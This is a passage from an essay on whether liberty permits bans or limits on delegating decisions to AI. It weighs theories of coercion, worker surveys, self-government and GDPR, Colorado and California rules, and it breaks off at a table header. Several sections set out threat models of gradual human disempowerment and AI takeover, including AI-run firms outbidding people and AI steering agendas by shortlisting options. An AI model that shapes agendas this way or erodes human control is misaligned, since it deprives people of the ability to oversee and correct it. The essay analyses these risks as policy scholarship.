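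The same reasoning applies to work. A man with no property may not eat food that belongs to others, farm their land or use their machines. To eat, he needs wages, so he has to accept some employer's terms. Hale concluded that property law coerces him into working for factory owners. But workers can also exert pressure by withholding their labour, and customers by withholding their money. In Hale's view, a person's income depends on how much of this pressure she can exert and resist.

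The workshop owner is coerced in this sense. She may not take timber without paying for it, and she can pay only if customers give her money that the law lets them keep. Once her rivals' AI has brought prices down, customers will pay her less for the same work. The firm's owner, who delegates willingly, faces the same customers, but she hardly gives in to them, since she would have delegated anyway.

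This helps supporters of a ban less than it seems to, because Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. If he is right, a ban coerces willing owners through fines, while the lack of one coerces reluctant owners through lost sales. The presumption of liberty then no longer favours willing owners merely because only they face a penalty. A legislator has to compare the two pressures, which means returning to the gains and losses in the numerical model of the trade.

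An objector can still say that pressure from customers differs in kind from pressure from a legislature. An owner who loses one customer can look for another, or sell garden benches instead of tables, but she can't change legislatures without moving abroad. Hale would probably answer that this is a difference of degree. He compared the price of a factory's goods to a tax on tobacco, because people can avoid paying either by not buying the product.

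### Cohen's locked room

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether people are free if each of them can escape a situation but they cannot all escape it. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key on the floor. Nobody tries to leave, though any of them could pick up the key and, with some effort, open the door. The door would let only one person out and then lock for good.

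Cohen held that each of the ten is free to leave, since nobody would stop her if she went for the key. But each has this freedom only if the others don't use theirs. He called the group collectively unfree because they cannot all leave. He thought workers under capitalism were in much the same position. Many could have started a small business, but there was room for only a few such businesses.

Suppose the furniture trade has 30 workshops, and enough customers will pay extra for furniture from firms run by people to keep three of them in business. Any one of the 30 owners could make a living from those customers, as long as three others haven't already done so, but all 30 could not. On Cohen's account, each owner is free to keep making decisions herself even though the owners as a group are not. The same may be true of timber buyers, if a few firms still want people to choose their wood.

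This is close to the reverse of the hockey players' problem. The way out of Cohen's room closes once somebody uses it, whereas a helmet puts a player at less of a disadvantage when others wear one too. Which pattern a trade follows depends on why owners find it hard to refuse to delegate. If too few customers care how a firm is run, one owner's refusal makes refusing harder for the next. If rivals are cheaper, each refusal makes the next one easier, and owners could gain from a pact not to delegate.

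A ban would let everyone who wants to keep humans involved do so, but it would also make each owner unfree to delegate. Cohen's prisoners did not suffer this kind of individual unfreedom. Collective unfreedom is also very common. For example, any one passenger can take the last seat on a bus, but they cannot all take it. Supporters of a ban would need to explain why everyone in the trade should be able to run a workshop by hand at the same time.

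### Olsaretti on acceptable alternatives

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti defends a definition of voluntary choice that does not depend on anyone's rights. On this definition, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being, rather than her own opinion, determines which alternatives are acceptable.

The word "because" makes an owner's reason for delegating matter. The furniture firm's willing owner delegates voluntarily if she does it because she likes it, even if stopping might bankrupt her. The workshop owner delegates to avoid the alternative, so whether she does so voluntarily depends on how bad that alternative is. If she would earn £35,000 a year by setting her own prices and £50,000 by delegating, she has voluntarily given up her role for money. If she would lose the workshop and her home by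 not delegating, and could find no decent job, she has not given up her role voluntarily.

*The free market, force and choice* (2009) separates voluntariness from freedom. Olsaretti gives two examples. One woman is free to leave a city in the middle of a desert but would die if she tried, so she does not stay voluntarily. Another lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the city has everything she wants. Without a ban, a desperate workshop owner resembles the woman in the desert, being free not to delegate but not delegating voluntarily. Under a ban, an owner who enjoys approving prices resembles the woman behind the fence, being unfree to delegate but approving prices voluntarily. An owner who wants to delegate under a ban is not free to do so and does not refrain voluntarily.

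Olsaretti also accepts the philosopher Ben Colburn's correction that a person's beliefs about her options can affect whether she chooses voluntarily. An owner who wrongly believes that she will be ruined without AI may therefore delegate involuntarily. In that case, accurate figures from her accountant would help her more than a ban.

The libertarian economist Anthony de Jasay objects to this definition in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. He argues that options are more or less acceptable, while a choice must be either voluntary or not. The objection is partly fair, since no one can say at exactly what income the workshop owner's decision stops being voluntary. But judges draw lines of this kind whenever they decide whether a person signed a contract under duress, and the cases well to either side of the line remain clear.

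The accounts give these verdicts on the four people:

| | Nozick | Olsaretti | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing owner | Voluntary | Voluntary | Little coercion, since she would delegate anyway |
| Workshop owner | Voluntary | Involuntary only if she delegates to escape an unacceptable alternative | Customers coerce her by withholding money |
| Timber buyer | Voluntary if the firm has a right to change her duties | Involuntary if she complies because she could find no other decent job | The firm coerces her, and she can threaten to leave |
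| Customer with a broken chair | Voluntary | Voluntary, since she can manage without the chair | The firm coerces her mildly, by controlling the refund |

Showing that someone delegates involuntarily is not enough to justify a ban. A disabled woman may let an AI run her household because the only alternative is a care home. Her choice is involuntary on Olsaretti's definition, but a ban would remove her only acceptable option and leave her with the care home. A ban protects people from pressure only if it improves their alternatives, as it might for the workshop owner by slowing her rivals.

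### What workers want to hand over

Most of the evidence on pressure concerns employees. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI to do the task completely.

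The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. An order to automate all tasks or a ban on automating any of them would go against workers' average wishes for about half of the tasks. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. Among the favourable responses, 69% gave freeing up time for more valuable work as a reason.

Workers also placed each task on a scale of human involvement, from 1 (none) to 5 (continuous). The middle level, an equal partnership between worker and AI, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

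Shao and colleagues treat these answers as a preference for human agency, but the survey asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker may have chosen a high level only because they expected the AI to make mistakes. The 28% who voiced worries about AI in their work most often worried that it was inaccurate or unreliable. The survey ended in May 2025, and AI has improved a lot since, so some of those workers might now be content with less involvement.

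Other workers object to AI on different grounds. In a February poll reported by Sanders (2026), many employees who didn't use AI said they preferred to work without it or had ethical objections. In a Gallup survey of more than 18,000 working Americans, 71% thought they and their coworkers should have at least some influence over new technology at work, but only 37% had it.

### Employers who require AI

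Some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, or to log a certain amount of time using AI, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The share of workers who are required to use AI at all is uncertain. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), 6% of 2,078 American workers said that their employer required it. Omni Calculator surveyed 918 employed Americans the same year and found that 22% had official tools they were "expected to use". Both are commercial surveys, and many people probably feel an expectation without calling it a requirement. In the Omni Calculator survey, 26% admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work.

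*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company's records, provides the best evidence on what happens when an employer requires staff to use AI. In March 2025, the company gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant for finding and summarising internal information. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries each a month. Anyone who fell short received a warning the first time, and repeated failures brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

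Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April. But many used it only to meet the quota. Among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use rose sharply towards the end of each month, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

The company halved the target in July, but its branches told staff at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 30%. Roughly 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales by the sales staff rose 7%.

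These employees had to use AI, but they did not have to let it decide anything, so the study shows compelled use, not compelled delegation. It lends some support to the worry that people would click through compulsory approvals without reading them.

Pressure to use AI can also come from colleagues, without any order from a boss. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use AI, some recruiters noted that peers were "closing" cases faster, and they weighed their own use of AI against the time it would save. One recruiter said they probably used it more than they realised, because it was everywhere.

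### A right to refuse

An objector can accept all of this evidence and still oppose a ban. If the wrong is that employers pressure the timber buyer to hand her work to AI, the law can forbid the pressure. It can give her a right to refuse and protect her from dismissal if she does. Her colleagues who like the AI could then keep using it, which a ban would prevent.

English law protects shop workers who refuse Sunday work without banning it for those who want it. Since 1994, most shop workers in England and Wales have been able to opt out of Sunday shifts by giving notice, and an employer may not dismiss them for it.

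The firm may want to hire only buyers who will use its AI, and some applicants would gladly agree. If applicants can sign away the right the objector proposes, firms will ask all of them to do so. If they can't, the law overrides a bargain between willing adults, as New York's bakery law did in *Lochner*. An objector who accepts that result concedes that an employee's weak position can justify limiting a contract. This limit is much narrower than a ban, though, and it may cost employers little. At the Chinese company, requiring less AI use came with higher sales.

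The right would protect the buyer from being ordered to delegate, but it would not guarantee her the work. Her employers could let the AI buy timber directly and make her redundant. If they kept her on and her colleagues placed three times as many orders by using AI, they would have an honest reason to promote the colleagues first. The critics are right that an employee may hand over her work involuntarily, and a right to refuse is a suitable remedy for being ordered to do so. But she would still face competition from people who are happy to use AI, as the workshop owner does.

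For customers, a right to refuse means a right to deal with a person, which some laws on human review already provide. Whether customers need this right depends on what they would have to go without if they refused the AI. Someone who dislikes a furniture firm's AI can buy her next chair elsewhere. But if every bank in the country served customers only through AI, she could not reasonably go without a bank account, and Olsaretti's definition would support her complaint. Requiring banks to keep some human staff would resolve that complaint and still let other customers use the AI.

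The workshop owner already has a right to refuse. No law makes her delegate, and no boss can dismiss her for setting her own prices. She lacks customers who will pay what her way of working costs, and the only right that would give her those customers is one that obliged people to buy her tables. English shopkeepers are in the same position on Sundays. The law lets a shop assistant refuse to work that day, but it does not stop the owner's customers from going to another shop that is open.

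That leaves the state with two ways to help her. It can restrict her rivals, through a ban or a milder rule, or it can improve her prospects if she refuses to delegate. Unemployment insurance and retraining would do the second. If she could expect a decent living without delegating, she would no longer delegate because she lacked an acceptable alternative, so her choice would be voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. Nobody else would lose the freedom to delegate. The help would not preserve her workshop as she likes to run it, but that loss is a different complaint from being forced to delegate.

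Coercion can therefore support a ban only for owners who meet three conditions: they would face something unacceptable if they refused, a ban would rescue them, and the state could not help them in a less restrictive way. An owner who could sell her tools and earn a decent wage in someone else's workshop does not meet the first, however much she would miss her own. Even if some owners meet all three, the ban would also bind willing owners whom nobody has coerced, and its supporters would still need the collective-action argument to justify it to them.

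## The reply from democratic self-government

A ban on delegation would bind many more people than the owners in one trade, and some of its supporters defend it on behalf of citizens in general. They offer two arguments, which are easy to confuse. According to the argument from collective liberty, citizens are free to set the terms of their common life, and one person's wish to delegate doesn't automatically override what they decide. According to the argument from the conditions of self-rule, people who hand enough decisions to AI will become unable to govern themselves, so a limit on delegation protects liberty.

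If citizens passed a ban because of a mistaken prediction, collective liberty would still lend it some support. The argument from the conditions of self-rule would not support that ban, but it could support one that most citizens opposed if its prediction were correct.

### A liberty that citizens hold together

In an 1819 lecture, the French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant distinguished two meanings of liberty. In the ancient republics, it meant deciding public matters such as war and peace together, while the community could interfere in almost anything a citizen did at home. Modern people mostly mean being left alone to choose their work and religion and how to use their property. Constant thought modern liberty suited his age better, but he warned that people absorbed in private life might give up their share of political power too easily.

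The liberty objection concerns modern liberty and starts from the premise that adults are entitled to settle matters that are their own. A supporter of collective liberty replies that some matters belong to everyone, such as which side of the road to drive on. The furniture firm's delegation also relies on common rules, since its AI can buy timber only if the law treats the order as the firm's. Citizens who make those rules can claim some say over who may act under them.

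If citizens vote to require that a human make a firm's hiring decisions, they exercise their liberty to govern themselves, but the firm's owners lose the liberty to delegate those decisions to AI. Neither the owners' loss nor the citizens' vote is enough to settle whether the requirement is justified.

Mill distrusted the word "self-government". He wrote in *On Liberty* that in practice it means the government "of each by all the rest", and a majority can oppress a minority as thoroughly as a king can. He also knew a version of the argument from collective liberty. The secretary of the United Kingdom Alliance, which wanted to prohibit the sale of alcohol, claimed a citizen's right to legislate whenever someone else's social act invaded his "social rights". He said drink sellers invaded his by causing disorder, by profiting from misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and by demoralising the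 society in which he had to develop. Mill thought this principle more dangerous than any single interference with liberty, because it could justify any of them.

This reply could justify interfering with the retired woman who lets an AI decide her meals. Her neighbour could say that everyone who does this weakens the society of capable people in which he has a right to live. If 80% of voters agreed with him, a ban would be popular, but her meals would still be a private matter.

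The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) suggested a way to tell such cases apart. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated what people want for themselves from what they want for others, and argued that counting what they want for others can deny some people equal respect. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour a ban on AI hiring, 45 because they want a person to read their own applications and 15 because they think employers who delegate are lazy. Without those 15 votes, the ban still wins 45 to 40. The same test would remove nearly all the support for a ban on AI grocery shopping.

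Collective liberty therefore gives some support to banning AI ballots and the furniture firm's delegation of hiring, but almost none to banning the delegation of grocery shopping. Even where it supports a ban, citizens can have the right to pass a law that is still a bad one, so the majority owes the people it restrains a reason other than being the majority.

### When institutions stop needing people

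The argument from the conditions of self-rule offers such a reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version in which no AI has to rebel or even disobey. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but the institutions also need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

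In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People therefore do most of the work and choose much of what the economy produces. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs most people to obey most laws without being forced. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states' need for their citizens encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights, and it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

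AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' work and taxes. Competition pushes firms to replace human work and judgment, so less money goes to workers, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages. Suppose a state raises £60 billion a year from working people. If they all strike for a month, it loses £5 billion. If AI does most of the work and people's taxes fall to £6 billion, the same strike costs the state £500 million. The strikers still have their votes and their right to strike, but much less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and can more easily ignore its citizens. Automating the police would also remove officers who might refuse orders.

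When people lose influence over one institution, others can more easily weaken their influence elsewhere, so one institution may not be able to correct another. For example, if the state tried to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. The income would also make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so solving the economic problem this way would make the political one worse.

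This might feel like progress for a time. Crime could fall, incomes could rise, and elections would continue, while officials increasingly adopted decisions made by AI systems that voters couldn't understand. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy, and people can no longer stop them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The liberty objection has difficulty with this chain because every step can be a voluntary act by the owner of a loyal AI. One furniture maker wrongs nobody by delegating, just as one car doesn't make a city's air unbreathable. But if the forecast is right, everyone loses political liberty, including people who never delegated anything. A city may limit cars, and the harm principle seems to allow a similar limit on delegation.

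Whether a ban on delegating decisions would help much is less clear, because the chain runs largely through work, taxes and force. If the law made the furniture firm keep one person to approve prices while AI and machines did everything else, the firm would still pay almost no wages for the state to tax. Kulveit and colleagues consider four groups of remedies:

- measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes;
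- limiting AI's influence, through required human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, taxes on AI revenue, and social norms;
- strengthening people's influence, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for them;
- researching how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

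They expect the limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Even on their account, then, a human-involvement mandate would mainly delay the process, and it would cover only critical decisions.

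### A loyal AI for every citizen

The AI delegates in that list support the objector's reply that people with loyal AI keep their influence by delegating, because the AI could bargain, lobby and read the small print for them.

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks such representatives would help somewhat but would not solve the problem. He supposes, for illustration, that people now hold 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and companies and states 20% each. If people get AI representatives, companies and states will get them too, and theirs will be better because they can pay for more computing power. A citizen who sues a large company today may face a better legal team, but she might still outsmart its members because they think with human brains. If both sides relied on AI, her cheap system would probably lose to the company's expensive one.

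Even if the law gave every AI the same ability, a company's many AI systems could share information and work towards one goal, while the systems of a million citizens would each have a different goal. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

This weakens the claim that private delegation is enough to protect people. But it hardly supports banning such delegation, since citizens without AI would face the same companies and officials with even less help. If anything, it favours restricting large organisations and letting the retired woman keep her assistant.

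### Counting the people in a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, try to make the loss of influence measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and it is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

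For example, in a council of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The size of a minimal coalition never changes, but by the last row the AIs can decide without any human, and the humans can't decide without an AI. A rule that every winning majority must include a human would stop the AIs from deciding alone, but the humans would still need an AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such human-participation thresholds, which set a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure.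 They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do it.

In their model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would fit this description too, so it matters who is in the coalition. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to recover from an end state controlled by AIs. The AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

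In the model, people can also lose influence when an AI controls the agenda by shaping the options they see. Boudreaux considers this more subtle than the other two ways, removing humans from decisions and giving AIs a vote. Suppose the council needs a site for a school, and its AI shortlists three out of forty. All five councillors are human and vote freely, so the council belongs in the top row of the table, yet nobody has looked at the other 37 sites. A participation threshold would not detect this. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles.

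The model provides a way of counting but no evidence that people are losing control. It does let supporters of limits ask for something more precise than a general ban, such as a threshold for military commands or the electricity grid. The liberty objection has little force against such a threshold, because people could still let AI buy their groceries and furniture.

### Who would dominate whom

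The worst versions of Kulveit's chain end in misery or extinction. On another view of liberty, people could lose their freedom well before anyone treated them badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit revived this view, which he traces to the Roman republic, in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people subject to it. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

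Interference without domination is possible as well, as when the retired woman's bank blocks an order because she asked it to.

The retired woman's AI doesn't dominate her while it follows her instructions and she can dismiss it, but the company that runs it might. The company can raise the price, withdraw the service or send out an update that changes how the AI treats her. This power would be small if a rival could take over her accounts within a day. If only this company's AI can read ten years of her records, however, she depends on the company's goodwill. We can assume that the AI is loyal now, but that doesn't answer Pettit's question of who could make it behave differently. The natural remedy is to make it easier for her to leave, or to limit what the company may change without her agreement. Banning her from using an AI would also end the company's power over her, but she would lose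 the service.

The same idea strengthens the worry about a state that no longer needs its citizens. Even if that state paid everyone generously, it would dominate them unless they could still hold it to account. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate people, so a market or a trend cannot. But many agents remain in Kulveit's chain, including governments and the owners of large companies.

Under the republican view of freedom, the people who would pass a ban also face limits. Pettit holds that a law need not dominate those it binds if citizens control the state on equal terms. He adds that minorities must be able to contest the state's decisions, since a majority that could impose whatever it liked would dominate them. The willing furniture makers would be entitled to a hearing and to a justification that considers their interests.

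### Doubts about the forecast

Kulveit's chain is a forecast, and there are historical examples against it. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one despite the oil money. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments court them because they vote. These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norwegians still work and pay tax, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been in a position where the state needs hardly anyone's labour.

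The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. He points out that its feedback only makes things worse, as though a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People organise against what they dislike, and others organise against them, so he expects AI's course to branch or even reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

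Jedlička is probably right that events won't go as predicted. But this is a weak reason to reject limits on delegation, because passing such limits is one way people resist. It is a stronger reason against urgent and sweeping measures, because it suggests there will be later chances to correct course.

Critics also question where the chain starts. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that it depends on institutions now serving people well enough for their corrections to work, and that a mistake about this would affect everything that follows. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that a majority in a liberal democracy already can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because legal protections stand in the way. The liberty objection defends some of those protections. Supporters of a ban should therefore measure any loss of control against the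 limited control people have now, rather than against a public that gets whatever it votes for.

The loss also has to be one that people can't repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to that. A society that runs its hospitals and railways with AI but can still change the arrangement is like a woman who can revoke her delegation. The best evidence for a drastic limit would be signs that people were losing the power to change such arrangements.

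Some people accept the forecast but deny that the outcome would be bad. The English aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats went on living well, and nearly everyone else gained. Humans could likewise keep their property and legal rights and trade with AIs that had become more powerful than them. If AIs' interests matter, their gains should count as well.

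Kulveit and colleagues mention the same aristocrats, citing the writer Beren Millidge, to show that owning the land was not enough to keep power. Both sides can agree about that, but they disagree about whether someone rich and safe loses anything important when she loses her say. Pettit would answer that she is safe only as long as the powerful allow it. The French and Russian aristocracies, for example, fared much worse than the English. The comparison also changes if the AI is loyal, because influence would then pass to whoever owns or commands the most capable systems. That would be oligarchy, and few people defend oligarchy on the ground that it might be peaceful.

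### Dean Ball's concession

Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of free societies, rejects both the displacement of humans and the alarm about it. He adapted *The Silent Consensus* from a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and presents its views as his own, not OpenAI's. He says people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. In his account, they hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

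The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." Ball also thinks believers in the consensus have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. He argued that if they had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

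But he acknowledged that he might be wrong. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may well have to be abandoned.

This concession is about a future that Ball rejects and doubts is close, so a supporter of a ban can't quote it as an endorsement of one now. It is still awkward for the liberty objection, because freedom of contract and a largely free market are obvious candidates for the tenets at risk. Anyone who agrees with Ball has to treat premise 5 as a rule for present conditions, open to revision if they change. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026) opens by quoting James Madison's question whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. Kulveit's strikers, who have kept their rights but lost their leverage, are a good example of what Madison feared.

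### Who should make the decision

If citizens may limit some kinds of delegation, somebody has to find out what they want once they have heard the arguments. AI companies can lobby existing legislatures, and so can furniture makers who want higher prices. A citizens' assembly is an alternative or a supplement. Its members are ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters changed it in a 2018 referendum.

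In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose an assembly to consider how fast the most advanced AI develops. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the race between laboratories, and between America and China, to a stag hunt. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after the hare if she suspects that the others will. Such a group needs assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way of checking on everyone and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators engaged by the laboratories and using the laboratories' own thresholds can't give a rival government that assurance.

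Landemore would prefer a larger process if there were a few years for it, but she doubts there is enough time. As described in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, people would deliberate in person in as many countries as possible, and the process would end in a global assembly. Ideally, there would also be local referenda.

Neither plan is about private delegation, but a national assembly could consider it. Choosing members by lot would make it hard for one trade to fill the assembly with its own people. The members could hear from the workshop owner, her customers and an upholsterer with chronic fatigue. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as suited to setting limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly might therefore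 decide which kinds of decision need a human, and leave officials to apply the rule.

A majority's claim to speak for citizens would be more credible after a fair procedure than after a poll. But the procedure would not protect the retired woman if 99 well-informed people heard her and then voted to make her plan her own menus. Whether she plans them would still be her decision, so she would need rights that bind an assembly as well as a parliament.

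### The voter and the retired woman

The voter and the retired woman both find a task tedious, both own a loyal AI, and may both be right that it does the job better. Yet Mill would have protected the retired woman's choice to delegate, but not the voter's. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that nobody can have a moral right to power over others. Because voting is such a power, he regarded the vote as a trust, which a citizen must use according to her honest opinion of the public good. He compared it to a juror's verdict. A juror who finds the evidence boring may not send an AI in her place, even one that can predict her views well.

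The voter could reply that most democracies let her abstain, and that if she may give up her share of power, she should also be allowed to hand it to an AI. But an abstainer leaves the decision to other citizens, who hold their votes on the same terms as she does. A voter who delegates to an AI brings in a participant to whom her fellow citizens never gave a vote. They have a claim to decide who takes part, whereas nobody has a comparable claim over the retired woman's choice of soup.

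But suppose her AI would mark the candidate she would have chosen. One such ballot changes nothing, but if one company's AI cast millions of them, the company would, in Pettit's terms, have power over everyone even if it never used that power. On Kulveit's argument, voting is also one of the few forms of influence that people keep after institutions stop needing their work. The retired woman's shopping gives her some influence too, since shops respond to what people buy, but she keeps that influence when an AI does the buying, because it still spends her money on what she likes.

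If the voter must cast her own ballot, she can still follow her AI's advice at every election. But whenever she disagrees with it, she can choose a different candidate without permission from the AI or the company that runs it.

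## Opt-in and tiered rules

A law that makes the voter mark her own ballot takes only a few minutes of her time at each election. A ban on delegating a firm's pricing or the management of a pensioner's savings would burden people much more, but legislatures have milder options. An opt-in rule forbids delegation by default but lets a person or firm choose it by a set procedure. A tiered rule gets stricter as the stakes rise, as decisions become harder to reverse, or as the delegator gets larger. Both leave people more liberty than a ban does. But a rule that leaves the furniture firm free to delegate may also leave the workshop owner across town at the same competitive disadvantage as before.

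### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already contains an opt-in for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly, such as the refusal of a loan. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this is a prohibition, which binds companies even if the person never invokes it.

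A company may still leave such a decision to a machine in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the company and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

If a company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person affected give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

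An applicant to the furniture firm could therefore agree to let its AI alone decide whether to hire her. But she has to agree freely, and European regulators doubt that applicants usually do, because they may not get the job if they refuse. The GDPR also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give, which would be a sensible condition for any standing authority.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) described the change as a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". National governments resisted, and in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the new structure. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the governments' draft kept the prohibition but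 made the contract exception easier to use. A company would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision, so an online lender with human staff could still rely on AI alone.

The governments announced their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies leave most decisions that significantly affect a person to a machine, provided they tell her and let her contest the result and reach a human. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records.

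The British version fits the liberty objection better because people can choose not to use their right to have a human involved. It also gives companies less reason to keep a human in the decision from the start.

### Colorado and California

Two American states will start applying rules of this kind on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed an act replacing a 2024 law that had never been implemented. The new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A business must tell people that it uses automation. If a decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let the person correct false data and offer "meaningful human review". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay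 the Colorado act's start, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defined a meaningful reviewer as someone with training and the authority to override the decision, who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But businesses must provide this review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) reports that the enacted law includes this condition. A furniture firm with 3,000 applicants for one job might argue that such review is not commercially reasonable.

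California's rules require businesses to give people either a way to opt out of an automated decision or an appeal to a human who can overturn it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that a business owes neither if it uses the system only to assess how well an applicant could do a job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant whom such a system rejects may therefore never have a person review the decision.

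| | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
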